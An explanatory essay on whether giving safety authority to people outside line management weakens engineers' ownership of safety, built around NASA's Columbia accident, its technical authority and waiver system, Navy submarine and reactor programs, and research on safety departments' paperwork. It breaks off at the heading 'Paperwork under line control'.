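# Whether separating safety authority from line management weakens engineers' ownership of safety

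## What does it mean to separate safety authority from line management?

Line management is the chain of managers responsible for building and delivering a product, including its cost and schedule. In organizations that build hazardous machines, these managers often also decide whether a machine is safe enough to use. Separating safety authority from line management means giving people outside that chain some or all of the power to make that decision, set safety requirements, grant exceptions to them and stop work. Investigators urged NASA to make this kind of separation after both of its shuttle accidents, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Some safety researchers object that separation can do harm, because engineers who see safety as another department's job may take less care over it themselves. Companies that develop AI face a version of the same choice when they set up a dedicated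 safety team that works apart from the teams building models and products.

Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam some two feet long came off the external fuel tank and hit the leading edge of the left wing. Analysts found the strike on film the next day and worried that the cameras had missed damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) lists three separate requests by NASA staff for pictures of the wing in orbit, all of which managers refused. The engineers assessing the damage relied on a mathematical model called Crater, which was not designed for that kind of impact. They expected some local heat damage but were unsure whether the structure would be damaged. Managers classed the strike as a problem to deal with between flights. On 1 February, as the orbiter, the winged part of the shuttle that carries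 the crew, came back through the atmosphere, superheated air entered through a breach in the wing and melted the aluminium behind it. The orbiter broke up 16 minutes before its planned landing, and all seven astronauts died.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's organization as well as the foam for the accident. The central remedy in its *Report Synopsis* is to separate the management of schedules and budgets from authority over technical specifications.

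### A tank that fails its test

Suppose a spacecraft carries a pressurized tank. An agency-wide standard fixes the tank's safety factor, the ratio between the pressure at which it bursts and the highest pressure it will meet in service, at 1.5. The program's engineers are using a new material and don't quite trust it, so the program sets itself a stricter figure of 1.7. A month before launch, a test tank bursts at 1.4. (The numbers are imaginary, but the set-up follows an example in NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, a guide for the agency's own staff.)

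The program manager is the line manager in charge of the whole program. She answers for the launch date and the budget as well as for the crew, and a new tank would delay her by three months. The alternative is a waiver, which is formal permission to proceed although the tank does not meet the requirement. A waiver can be legitimate, since the standard may be older than the design, or the margin may cover a load this tank will never bear. But if the program manager signs it, she is judging a request whose refusal would delay her own program.

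Under NASA's rules, who can approve an exception depends on whose requirement the tank has missed. Had it burst at 1.6, it would have missed only the program's own requirement, which the program could have relaxed by itself. At 1.4 it breaks the agency standard, so the program has to ask a technical authority. Technical authorities are engineers outside the program who own its technical requirements and decide on exceptions. NASA has them for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health and medical matters. A single waiver may need approval from more than one, and NASA notes in its guidance on software requirements that approval from both the engineering and safety authorities is not uncommon.

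The request goes first to the program's chief engineer, who works alongside the program but is not part of it. He consults pressure vessel specialists, because the answer has to reflect the engineering organization's view and not just his own, and makes sure someone at the right level rules on the request. That ruling binds the program. According to NASA, the program manager can accept it, appeal to the next level of management and eventually to the head of the agency, or withdraw the request and fix the tank.

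The program manager also remains formally responsible for the outcome. On its *Office of Chief Engineer* page, NASA still assigns the safe conduct of a program to its manager, even though someone else now has the power to approve waivers.

A safety organization is a department that analyses, checks or audits safety but does not build the product. Its staff might work out what a burst tank would do to the wiring next to it, or notice that a test certificate is missing, but they may have no power to refuse anything. A safety organization can employ hundreds of people and hold no safety authority. This is one reason the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Executive Summary* has separate entries for a technical authority with complete control over requirements and waivers and for a safety assurance organization with authority over safety oversight.

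Safety staff are independent when the program they oversee does not control their budget, careers or conclusions. A separate box on the organization chart does not guarantee this. NASA tries to make its engineering technical authorities independent by paying them from funds outside the program and having engineering managers sign their performance appraisals. Before the Columbia accident, shuttle safety staff were much less independent. Programs "bought" safety services from NASA's field centers, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board observed that the safety experts therefore depended on the programs they oversaw for their living.

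### Four jobs that can move

People who argue about separation often speak as if safety were one thing that either sits with the program or doesn't. In the tank case it comes to at least four jobs:

- **Setting requirements.** Somebody chose 1.5, and somebody has to decide whether 1.4 will do this once. Waivers belong here, since a waiver changes the requirement for a single case.
- **Analysing hazards.** Somebody has to work out how the tank could burst, how likely that is and what it would take with it.
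- **Checking compliance.** Somebody has to confirm that the test took place, that the test was the right one and that the tank going into the spacecraft matches the tank on the drawing.
- **Stopping work.** Somebody has to be able to hold the launch.

An organization can move any one of these and leave the rest where they are. NASA mainly gave its technical authorities control over requirements and waivers. Working engineers still do the detailed analysis, and because the program pays them, NASA bars them from serving as technical authorities. The power to stop work is less clearly divided. A technical authority who refuses a waiver can hold up the tank. But one who merely disagrees with another program decision, such as a choice between two designs that both meet the standard, can record a dissent and send it up the hierarchy. The program manager may generally continue "at risk" while their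 superiors settle the disagreement.

An organization can also separate only the checking from line management. The Aerospace Corporation, a research center that supports the US government, reviews Air Force rockets from the design stage onward and writes a formal letter stating that a vehicle is ready for launch, but it does not run the launch program. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described a 2002 proposal to give an independent safety function the power to stop a launch. That function would hold one of "three keys" to every launch, NASA and its operating contractor would hold the other two, and any one of the three could keep the shuttle on the ground.

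The power to stop work can also move down to the people doing it. NASA officials told the Board in early briefings that any employee could halt an operation at the first sign of a problem. The Board concluded that this was not true in practice, but the idea is coherent, and it takes authority away from line managers without giving it to a separate department. If anything, an engineer who can stop the launch herself has more reason to think about whether the tank is safe.

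Hazard analysis is harder to classify. The Board's main organizational recommendation was to create an independent technical authority that would take on much of this work: standards, waivers, integrated hazard analysis, the hazard reporting systems and a check of launch readiness. But the Board also found that NASA's system safety engineering was already separate from mainstream engineering and too weak to affect design. Both points can hold because analysts can work apart from designers and still have no authority over them. That arrangement may well combine the drawbacks of separation and integration.

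Evidence about one kind of separation therefore applies only loosely to another. If specialists elsewhere do the hazard analysis, the tank's designers lose work that would have taught them how their tank fails. If a technical authority takes over the waiver decision, the designers keep all their engineering work, but their manager can no longer approve waivers. The two changes probably affect the designers quite differently, so an argument against the first may not apply to the second.

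### What ownership consists of

"Ownership" has two meanings here. When the Board said it wanted a technical authority to "own" the hazard reporting systems, it meant that the authority should control them. NASA's guide for staff avoids the word in that sense because "no one really owns a requirement". In the other sense, ownership of safety is the responsibility engineers feel for the safety of their own work, and the effort and knowledge they bring to it. Dilution is a fall in that ownership caused by giving safety authority to someone else.

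Making one person formally responsible for safety does little to keep engineers' own sense of responsibility from being diluted. NASA's *Waiver FAQs* adopts the principle that responsibility must rest with an individual, because if nobody can identify the one person responsible, then no one really is. That is a sensible rule for signatures. But the program manager signs the form, and the person who knows why the weld looks odd is probably four levels below her. Whether that person feels responsible is a matter of psychology, which can't be read from an organization chart.

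Felt responsibility is the most familiar part of ownership. A tank designer who feels responsible would regard a burst tank as her own failure. If that feeling weakened, an observer in the design office would hear people ask whether the safety department had signed off, and less often whether the tank would hold. Engineers would report the 1.4 result where a form required it but keep vaguer worries to themselves, and after a failure they would point to the safety department's approval.

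Effort is easier to measure. With diluted effort, designers would run few tests beyond those the reviewer expects, and their analyses would arrive late and thin. The clearest sign would be a rise in the number of errors in the work designers submit for review. The number left after review would be a poor measure, because a good reviewer can hide a decline in the designers' work by catching the extra errors.

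Loss of knowledge takes longer to show. A designer who has not done a hazard analysis for five years may have to call the safety department to find out what would happen to the rest of the spacecraft if their part burst. Even excellent hazard reports may sit in a database that no designer opens. An observer could test for this by asking designers how their part is most likely to fail and comparing their answers with the reports.

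An engineer can have one part of ownership without the others. They may feel entirely responsible for a tank but know too little about it, or know it thoroughly but no longer care. A symptom alone also doesn't establish that ownership has been diluted. A team may run fewer tests because its budget shrank, or report fewer worries because managers punished the last person who reported one. To attribute such a decline to separation, one would have to compare the team before and after the separation, or compare it with a similar team that kept its safety authority.

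The Columbia accident doesn't clearly support either side. The staff who asked for pictures of the wing plainly felt responsible for it but lacked the power to get the pictures. But after managers had set the matter aside, engineers across NASA kept exchanging worried e-mails about the damage, and according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, they generally sent them only to people in their own field and at their own level of seniority. That could be a sign of weak ownership, or it could equally be that they had learned that pushing further was useless.

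### Two claims that can both be true

Supporters of separation argue that a manager responsible for cost and schedule will, under pressure, accept risks that someone without that pressure would refuse. Opponents argue that engineers who know someone else has the final say will feel less responsible, try less hard and learn less, making the organization less safe despite the extra paperwork.

The argument for separate safety authority is compatible with the concern that it weakens engineers' ownership. The first is about what happens to a problem after somebody finds it, and the second is about whether anybody finds it. In a made-up example with 100 flaws too dangerous to fly with, engineers find 90, and a program manager under pressure waives one in five of those, or 18. In total, 28 flaws fly, 10 because nobody found them and 18 because the manager waived them.

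Now a technical authority takes over the waivers and lets through only one in twenty of the flaws the engineers find. If the engineers still find 90 flaws, about 14 or 15 fly. If they slacken and find 80, 24 fly, which is still fewer than before, although the critics would be right that the engineers had become less careful. If they find only 70, between 33 and 34 fly, and the organization is less safe than it was at the start, even though decisions on waivers have improved as the reformers promised.

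If engineers find a share *c* of the flaws and somebody waives a share *w* of what they find, the organization fixes a share *c*(1 − *w*). Separation is meant to lower *w*, but the objection is that it also lowers *c*. With these figures, separation does net harm only if the engineers go from finding 90 flaws to finding fewer than about 76. This calculation leaves out flaws that the safety organization finds itself, which would count in favour of separation. It also assumes that *c* falls only once, but *c* could continue to fall for years as the engineers who once did their own hazard analysis retire and their knowledge is lost.

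## Why did the Columbia board want safety authority taken out of the shuttle program?

Foam had been falling off the shuttle's external tank for more than twenty years before a piece of it broke Columbia's wing. Engineers had recorded it many times. In the calculation above, foam was a flaw that engineers had found and managers had accepted. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board therefore spent much of chapter 7 of its report on who had the right to accept such a flaw, and why nobody outside the shuttle program was in a position to object.

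### A program that judged its own risks

Under NASA policy in 2003, headquarters decided what the programs had to achieve on safety and monitored them from outside. Program managers were responsible for safety itself and could organize the work as they saw fit. Safety staff were supposed to be senior enough to "maintain independence", but the Board concluded that NASA had never been willing to give them the status that independence required.

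Programs paid NASA's field centers for safety staff, so a program's budget affected how much safety support it could have. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld write in *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident* that each program also chose which of NASA's safety standards to apply and could adjust them as it liked, so the standards worked more like guidelines.

The shuttle program manager was responsible for overall shuttle safety and had a safety staff of one. The many other people who worked on shuttle safety belonged to the main contractor, United Space Alliance, or to field centers such as Johnson Space Center in Houston. According to the Board, the chief of Johnson's shuttle safety division held four roles at once. These included running the division for the center, serving as the program's safety manager, and leading a safety review for headquarters before each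 launch. In that review he had to give an independent assessment of his own work. NASA's inspector general had criticized the overlapping job descriptions in March 2001, almost two years before the accident.

In a written statement to Congress in September 2003, Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who chaired the Board, objected that NASA had placed schedule, cost, staffing, technical specifications, waivers and safety in one office (House Committee on Science, *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report*, 2003). His concern was that if a higher authority made the schedule its top priority, that office could trade safety upgrades for time without anyone else having to agree. He thought this system was excellent for knowing whom to blame afterwards but poor for maximizing safety.

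This argument is about incentives, and there is less evidence that they drove particular decisions about Columbia. NASA had promised to complete the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004. In December 2002, briefing charts for its leaders projected a delay of up to 45 days but left the date unchanged. Gehman told the House Committee on Science that the people working on the shuttle described enormous schedule pressure and that every senior manager denied it. He also said the Board was not claiming that schedule pressure caused the accident. Kenneth Hess, another Board member, thought the pressure had influenced decisions during the flight but called the evidence circumstantial.

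### Why the safety staff said so little

Safety staff sat with the Debris Assessment Team, the engineers who analysed the foam strike, and on the Mission Management Team, the managers who ran the flight. The Board found that they were largely silent in both groups.

The board gave two reasons, which call for different remedies. The first is that people whose jobs the program paid for had reason not to contradict it. Gehman said much the same of the working engineers, who were not going to tell their boss that he was in trouble. The second is that safety staff lacked knowledge, because they had few means of doing detailed analysis themselves. They could approve the engineers' work on trust or argue against it in a committee where the other side nearly always knew more. Independent funding would make it safer for them to speak, but a safety officer who had never analysed a foam strike would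 still have little to say.

To catch the mistake in the analysis of Columbia's foam damage, safety staff would have had to know the limits of Crater, the mathematical model used, and ideally also who had stopped running it. Boeing had recently moved the Crater work from Huntington Beach, California, to Houston, and few of the experienced engineers were willing to move with it. In an October 2002 risk assessment, the shuttle program predicted that this transfer would make flights riskier until the end of 2003. Columbia's flight was the first on which the Houston engineers worked without guidance from California. The foam was about 400 times larger than the objects Crater could properly model, yet nobody in Houston asked the old team for help, and safety staff added no check of their own.

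United Space Alliance gave the job of hazard analysis to Boeing, and from 2001 NASA's shuttle program no longer required Boeing to consider the shuttle as a whole. Boeing analysed one subsystem at a time, which made it harder to see how a piece of the tank could damage the wing. An older hazard report covered debris strikes, but the Board judged it useless for making decisions. No office in the program's management was responsible for assessing the total risk.

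### Who decided that foam was normal

Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld put the number of critical items on the shuttle at about 20,000. The program tracked 5,396 of them, including 4,222 whose failure could destroy the shuttle. By their count, 3,222 critical items flew under waivers. The Board counted 3,233, all in the most dangerous class, which would be about three-quarters of the 4,222. More than a third of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

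Many of the waivers would have existed under any authority, because the shuttle was an old design and NASA granted a waiver whenever it could not redesign or replace a critical part. The missing reviews are better evidence for the Board's view than the number of waivers. A risk that looked acceptable in 1990 may look different after another ten years of wear and flight experience, and nobody independent of the program was responsible for reassessing it.

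Foam shedding was among the waived items, and NASA had tried fixes that failed. The program also had much influence over how people classified it. Staff called a problem "in-family" if they had met it before, analysed it and believed they understood it, and "out-of-family" if it was outside their experience. Foam that had fallen for twenty years without causing a disaster counted as in-family. By 2000, according to Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld, the shuttle's safety review panel could examine only out-of-family problems, which in effect excluded foam. NASA's problem-reporting database also included a foam strike only if someone had declared it an in-flight anomaly, so a person searching it would not have seen the full trend.

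Two flights before Columbia's, foam struck one of the solid rocket boosters. At the review before the next launch, managers repeated earlier assessments of foam loss and cleared the flight. They did not discuss the incident at the review for Columbia. After foam had hit Columbia too, the chair of the Mission Management Team asked for the reasoning behind that earlier clearance and called it "lousy" in an e-mail that the Board quotes.

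Gehman told the House Committee on Science that the only safe way he could see to catch problems like the foam was to have people with no interest in cost or schedule review every waiver and exception. But a congressman had just reminded him that outside reviewers had missed the foam too. None of the external advisory groups had warned about it, nor had the commission that investigated Challenger, and Gehman said this had struck the Board forcefully. A permanent authority has an advantage over a visiting panel because it would have to decide on every waiver. Even so, people free of schedule pressure can still overlook a flaw, as they did with the foam.

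### Independence that NASA gave and took back

NASA had tried separate safety offices before. In the early 1960s, its human spaceflight program funded an Office of Reliability and Quality Assurance, which had disappeared from the organization charts by 1963. After a fire killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 capsule in 1967, Congress set up an outside Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel and made NASA create separate safety offices. The Board notes that these offices got their money from the programs they oversaw.

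In 1986 the Rogers Commission, which investigated the loss of Challenger, called for a safety office that reported directly to the head of NASA, had direct authority over safety throughout the agency and had no program responsibilities. NASA created an office that July, but its chief did not get direct authority, and safety staff elsewhere still relied on programs and field centers for their funding. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, concluded that NASA still had no independent and effective safety organization. It called for central funding, which NASA had still not introduced when the Columbia board reported in 2003.

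Meanwhile, NASA had come under pressure to cut back. The 1995 Kraft report described the shuttle as mature and advised NASA to reduce its safety and quality staff. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld say the report dismissed people with safety concerns as part of a "safety shield conspiracy". In 1996 NASA began handing shuttle operations to a single contractor, which eliminated tens of thousands of government inspection points. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel reviewed the contract that November and concluded that it had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, an independent assessment team found that NASA's safety organization was not independent enough and that the shuttle program was using past success to justify more risk.

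The shuttle's safety review panel gradually lost its independence without anybody abolishing it. NASA set up the panel in 1981 to examine new hazards and the reasons for closing old ones, and its chair and members came from the safety organizations. According to Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld, the program first asked to have a few people advise the panel. Some years later program representatives were full members, and then they began to lead it. By 2000 they outnumbered the safety engineers, and the program office had taken over responsibility for the panel. The chair also came from the program, which broke a NASA-wide rule. Somebody proposed taking away the safety engineers' votes, but dropped the idea after an uproar.

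The Board read this history as a series of half-measures, in which NASA never gave its safety bodies the independence that reviewers had asked for. One could also read it as a warning that the Board's own remedy, a new authority, could weaken in the same way. Gehman described a cycle in which NASA tightens its management after a disaster and budget and schedule pressure then gradually loosens it. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld offer a simple model of the same process. Budget cuts and pressure to perform reduce safety efforts, and a run of successful flights makes people complacent. Because accidents usually take a while to follow, the cuts appear to do no harm and lead to further cuts.

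This history also gives some support to the worry that separate safety offices weaken engineers' ownership of safety. In the years before the Apollo fire, contractors and project offices handled most safety work, in what the Board calls a "loose federation", and NASA had a reputation for excellent safety engineering. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld write that in early NASA and the Apollo years, people were expected to speak up and "what if" questions were a critical part of every design review. Engineers apparently felt strong ownership without much of a safety department. But that period also ended in a fatal fire, and NASA's budget, workforce and task all changed in later decades, so we can't conclude from the comparison that separate safety offices caused the decline.

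### What the Board recommended

The Board wanted NASA to change who controlled the shuttle's technology. It also considered reforming NASA's policies and procedures, which it thought useful but limited, and grounding the shuttle, which it did not favour. It made three organizational recommendations.

| Recommendation | What would change | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| R7.5-1 | A new Technical Engineering Authority would own the shuttle's technical requirements and all waivers to them, and take charge of the approach to hazards | NASA headquarters, directly |
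| R7.5-2 | The headquarters safety office would take direct command of the shuttle program's entire safety organization | A source independent of the program |
| R7.5-3 | The shuttle's integration office would cover every part of the shuttle, including the orbiter | Not specified |

R7.5-1 is the most detailed recommendation. The new authority would set standards, run the hazard reporting systems, check launch readiness, and be the only body that could grant waivers. It would study trends and risks at every level from subsystems upward, carry out the integrated hazard analysis that the program had stopped requiring, and be responsible for analyzing how individual parts can fail and the effects of those failures. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and approve the terms for recertifying the aging shuttle. It would have no responsibility for the program's schedule or cost.

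For foam, the power to decide what counts as an anomaly may have mattered more than the power to refuse a waiver. Under R7.5-1, program managers could no longer have avoided scrutiny of foam by treating it as familiar. The Board also believed that safety experts in a healthier organization would have had the authority to test how well the wing's leading edge could withstand an impact. NASA had not run such tests, and when the Board ran them after the accident, it found that foam could do considerable damage.

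R7.5-3 addresses a more ordinary failure, poor coordination within the program. The integration office was supposed to track how the shuttle's parts affected one another, but it handled every system except the orbiter, and the orbiter office usually sent nobody to the integration office's control board. Responsibility for the foam moved between offices. Better coordination might have helped even if the program had kept all its authority over safety.

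In the same chapter as R7.5-1, the Board says that an independent function should be able to shut down flight preparations, or step in after launch when something goes wrong, although the recommendation itself does not spell out a power to stop a launch. The Board left the organization chart to NASA. Gehman told the House Committee on Science that the new authority should be independent of the shuttle program but remain inside NASA.

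Funding the authority from headquarters would stop a program manager from cutting its budget, but headquarters was under pressure too. The station deadline came from the top of the agency, and staff had screensavers that counted down the days to it. An authority funded by headquarters could refuse a program manager more easily than it could refuse the head of NASA. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld suggest that standards enforced from outside could protect safety work from schedule and budget pressure, a more radical separation than the Board proposed.

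### How the Navy divides authority

The Board's main evidence that its proposal could work came from three organizations with good safety records. One, the Aerospace Corporation, reviews Air Force launches. The Board cited a failure rate of 2.9 percent for those launches, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial ones. The other two were part of the US Navy, and NASA had begun studying them in August 2002, five months before Columbia's last flight, in a project called the NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange.

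SUBSAFE is the Navy's program for keeping water out of submarines and helping them recover if it gets in. The Navy started it two months after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. Program managers build and maintain the submarines, but they do not control the safety requirements. Sullivan (2003), the rear admiral in charge of ship design and engineering at the Naval Sea Systems Command, told Congress that his directorate was the authority for SUBSAFE's technical requirements. In its interim report on its exchange with the Navy, NASA (2002) found that the Navy checked compliance with the requirements twice, once through the managers responsible for the work and once through a separate organization, and that it made little use of waivers.

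If the tank with a safety factor of 1.4 were on a Navy submarine and covered by SUBSAFE, a program manager who wanted to relax the requirement would need the agreement of two organizations, the engineers who own the requirement and the people who verify compliance. The shipyard's managers would still have to control the work and check it before the verifiers arrived.

Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion plants from research and design through operation to disposal, goes further in joining safety to engineering. In the second report on the exchange, NASA (2003) concluded that Naval Reactors had built safety so thoroughly into its ordinary work that "a quality or safety office per se is unnecessary". The people who design and maintain the plants are personally accountable for safety. Critical decisions require the agreement of the program manager and every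 relevant technical manager.

The Board drew the same contrast, writing that in Naval Reactors safety matters belong to the technical authority and are "not merely relegated" to a separate office with oversight duties. An engineer there who doubts a weld can't assume that a safety department will deal with it. The organization also encourages minority opinions, and when nobody offers one, managers have to examine the question critically themselves. By the Board's figures, the nuclear Navy had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident.

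Naval Reactors complicates the case for simply moving safety out of the program, because NASA describes it as having total responsibility for both program management and safety. That sounds like the concentration of duties that Gehman criticized in the shuttle office. But the shuttle program could waive its own requirements, while a program manager at Naval Reactors can't decide alone and needs the technical managers to agree. Naval Reactors is also separate from the fleet, which operates the ships within limits that Naval Reactors sets. The Board could therefore say that Naval Reactors separates technical authority from program management, even though both sit in the same organization.

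It is uncertain how far these examples support the recommendation. The Board picked successful organizations, and they differ from the shuttle program in many ways besides how they divide authority. NASA describes Naval Reactors as very stable, with long relationships with three main contractors and a fairly small number of critical suppliers. Naval Reactors also trains its people continually and has a short chain of command. In its earlier report, NASA warned that submarines and spacecraft differ in how much they build on earlier designs and in the opportunities to recover from a critical failure. Any of these factors might explain part of the Navy's record. Admiral Skip Bowman, then head of Naval Reactors, said in testimony published by SpaceRef that he was not qualified to judge the causes of the Columbia accident or to suggest changes to NASA, though he thought Congress might draw useful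 conclusions from his account.

NASA's team listed stronger independent organizations for safety analysis and compliance checking, along with stronger engineering organizations, among the opportunities to consider. It did not conclude that the agency could do without separate safety staff. Keeping such staff may be sensible for an agency whose engineering departments had lost people and expertise. Naval Reactors can do without a safety office because its engineers already do the safety work, but abolishing NASA's office would not have given NASA such engineers.

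### Independent of managers, close to engineers

In finding F7.4-4, the Board complained that system safety, the discipline that studies how a whole system could cause an accident, was cut off from mainstream engineering and hidden among other safety specialties at headquarters. A critic of separation could have made much the same complaint, so the finding seems at first to contradict the Board's main recommendation to take safety authority out of the shuttle program.

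Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld reconcile the two positions by arguing that system safety needs independence from project management "but not engineering". NASA did the reverse. Its safety staff relied on program managers for money but worked in quality assurance departments, away from the designers. Those departments often had low status among engineers, so a safety analyst might have little influence on a design even when she understood it. They also describe "cosmetic system safety", in which staff keep careful hazard logs that merely justify what managers and engineers have already decided.

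The Board mainly argued for separating safety authority from program managers. It wanted technical and safety engineers to own requirements and waivers, with a voice "equal to yet independent of Program Managers". That would leave the designers' own work unchanged and could even strengthen their position, since a designer could take a worry to someone other than the manager whose launch date it threatened.

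Hazard analysis is a less clear case. The program had stopped asking its contractor for an integrated analysis, so giving that task to the new authority would have taken no work from the designers at the time. But R7.5-1 also covers subsystem risk analysis and ownership of the failure analyses for individual parts, work much closer to a designer's daily job. Whether designers would learn from that work or lose touch with it depends on who does it. If the authority drew its analysts from working engineers and kept them in contact with the design, it would resemble Naval Reactors. A staff of full-time reviewers could lead to the isolated safety engineering that F7.4-4 describes.

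R7.5-2 carries a greater risk of that kind. Putting the shuttle's safety staff under a headquarters office would free them from the program manager and probably make it easier for them to speak in meetings, but it would not bring them closer to the designers. The Board had found system safety hidden among other disciplines at headquarters, and the recommendation contains nothing to prevent this from happening again.

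The Board also warned NASA that adding safeguards does not always make a system safer. It took this from normal accident theory, which holds that accidents are bound to happen in complex, hazardous systems because their parts interact in ways nobody foresees. An extra safeguard adds complexity, which can itself cause a failure. Yet the Board also complained that NASA had cut inspections, and it praised organizations for investing in "redundant technical authorities".

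The Board's recommendations both move decisions and add checks. Making the technical authority the only body that can grant waivers moves a decision and need not add a step. An independent review of launch readiness adds a check to those that the program, the contractor and the headquarters safety office already made. The Board gave no rule for deciding when there are too many checks. It warned about complexity, but a check can also do harm in a simpler way if the engineers whose work it covers begin to rely on it.

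## How could a separate safety organization make engineers care less about safety?

Engineers can come to rely on a safety department without anyone telling them to. Sidney Dekker, a safety scientist, raises this possibility in *Creating an Effective Safety Department*, a chapter of his *Field Guide to Understanding 'Human Error'*. One airline he flew for had only one person in its safety department. He thinks this could in many ways be a good thing, because staff were less likely to leave safety to the department and concern themselves only with operations. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board took a much less favorable view when it found that the shuttle program manager had a safety staff of one.

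Other critics blame safety departments' paperwork, safety staff who know too little about the work, or safety staff whom nobody listens to. These complaints often appear together, but they lead to different predictions, and only some are reasons to give safety authority back to line managers.

### Leaving safety to the department

Suppose the company building the tank sets up a safety department and gives it the hazard analysis. The tank's designer now knows that a specialist will work out how it could burst. Her manager judges her on the tank's weight, cost and delivery, so she puts her time into those. When she notices a weld that looks slightly rough, she assumes that the analyst will deal with it. The analyst works from drawings, which show every weld as perfect, so nobody examines this one, even though both of them do their jobs competently.

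The designer relaxes because she trusts the safety department and because it has taken over work she used to do herself. She would have less reason to relax if the department only decided on waivers, because someone has to find a flaw before anyone asks for a waiver.

Dekker bases his point on experience, not measurement. He warns about what a safety department can do to everyone else but does not propose abolishing it. He also sees drawbacks in having almost no safety department, because the organization may then lack information about safety and be unable to respond adequately to incidents.

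Some companies have merged the safety role into project management because of the same worry. Robert Long, in *‘Professional’ Challenges for the Safety ‘Industry’*, describes large organizations that consulted him while doing this. They had found that a separate role "inhibits collective ownership of risk", and one executive told him that safety does not work as a "bolt on". This closely matches the claim that separation dilutes ownership, but the evidence is a consultant's conversations with clients who had already decided on the merger. The executives may be right about their own staff, but they might also like the merger because it saves salaries or removes an obstacle. And a safety specialist who works for the project manager depends on the person whose schedule she may need to delay, as shuttle safety staff did.

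The claim would be doubtful if the work designers submitted for review contained no more errors after a company set up a safety department than before. It might even contain fewer, because a designer who expects an expert to read her analysis may take more care over it, if only to avoid embarrassment. We can't tell from Dekker's airline or Long's clients which effect is stronger, but experiments on shared checking can help.

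### Paperwork in place of safety

A safety department can also make engineers' work worse without changing how responsible they feel. If its forms and reviews take a designer four hours a week, she loses about five working weeks a year, some of which she might have spent testing tanks.

*The bureaucratization of safety* (Dekker, 2014) examines how safety has increasingly become something that bureaucracies measure and account for. A safety department can't point to the accidents that didn't happen, but it can show procedures, training records and falling incident counts. Senior managers want to see these, so the department asks engineers for more paperwork. In *Making Your Safety Department Work*, a chapter from an earlier edition of the *Field Guide*, Dekker says that safety staff often get pushed into making monthly bar charts that hardly anyone uses and compiling records just to show compliance.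 Colleagues may notice the department only when it slows production.

Dekker and Pitzer (2015) argue that safety organizations and the safety profession are part of the reason progress on safety has stalled. They attribute this to myths that safety management has adopted, such as the beliefs that compliance is the key to safety and that better barriers always make people safer.

Rae and Provan (2019), two safety researchers at Griffith University in Australia, draw a distinction that makes the complaint more precise. In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, they use "safety work" for activities whose primary purpose is to manage safety, and "the safety of work" for the actual prevention of injury. A hazard meeting is safety work whether or not it prevents anything. They argue that safety work is primarily a performance. Because it is extremely hard to measure whether people are safer,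 organizations accept evidence of safety work instead. In the tank's case, managers would check whether the hazard log is complete because they have no easy way to tell whether the tank will hold.

Engineers who spend years producing such evidence could start to equate it with safety. On The Safety of Work, the podcast he hosts with Rae, Provan describes something similar in accident investigations. He says that the more requirements a company adds to an investigation, the more the investigator concentrates on meeting them instead of learning from the accident.

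Rae and Provan do not conclude that companies should stop doing safety work. A company that did none could not convince outsiders that it was doing enough, and so could not stay in business. Some paperwork may therefore be necessary even if it prevents no injuries. Their model is conceptual. It explains why safety work could become disconnected from safety, but it doesn't measure how far this has happened in any particular company.

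### What safety staff do all day

For *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) interviewed 12 mid-level and senior safety professionals every month for six months, and a researcher embedded with them observed for more than 240 hours. The team then sorted the professionals' tasks into four kinds of safety work that Rae and Provan had proposed. According to *Smoke Screen Safety*, a blog post critical of the scheme, social work affirms that the organization values safety, demonstrated work proves this to outsiders, administrative work sets and follows rules, and physical work changes the working environment.

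The safety professionals concentrated on the social, demonstrated and administrative kinds of safety work. The researchers found no work directed at reducing safety risks to workers. The professionals often could not say what a task was meant to achieve, and their advice came second to line managers' objectives.

The results are striking and come from direct observation, but 12 people is a small sample. The researchers used categories that two of them had devised, so the study doesn't independently confirm the model behind it. According to the blog post, the four categories leave out helping people to tackle risk. They also fit engineering rather awkwardly. An analyst who works out how a tank might burst changes nothing physical until somebody redesigns the tank, so it isn't obvious which category her work belongs in.

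The bigger problem here is that Provan and his co-authors studied safety staff. They did not compare engineers who had a safety department with engineers who had none, so the study can't show that having one made anybody care less about safety. It also found that these safety professionals were already closely aligned with line management, so if their work did little to reduce risk, too much independence is unlikely to be the reason.

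*Benefactor or burden* (Provan, Dekker and Rae, 2018), an earlier interview study at an energy company, suggests that safety professionals were themselves in an uncomfortable position. It describes them as caught between personal influence and formal authority, and unsure whether they should be insiders or independent of the organization. According to the podcast, safety staff value belonging and involvement but need authority for some of their work. A company that gives them more authority may therefore weaken their sense of belonging and involvement, and vice versa.

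*A qualitative survey of factors shaping the role of a safety professional* (Van Wassenhove, Foussard and colleagues, 2022) cites a review that covered 30 years and more than 100 publications and found little empirical research on the work of safety staff.

The ethnography also concerns injuries to workers, while the shuttle dispute concerned the safety of a machine. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, calls workplace safety and the safety of engineered products almost totally different fields. She was criticizing Erik Hollnagel, another critic of conventional safety management, for treating them as similar and for describing a kind of safety engineering she had hardly ever seen in 40 years of practice. Her objection applies to this evidence too. A safety officer who makes sure welders wear goggles has a different job from an analyst who works out whether the weld will hold, so we might not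 learn much about the analyst's work from finding that the officer spends all week on forms.

Leveson also argues that safety need not compete with productivity, because accidents badly hurt production and operators can concentrate more on efficiency when they don't have to worry that a slip will cause a tragedy. So a safety task that takes up a designer's time may still raise productivity overall. Critics need to show that the task does too little good to justify the hours, which a company could check by counting how many entries in its hazard logs led to a design change.

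### Paperwork under line control

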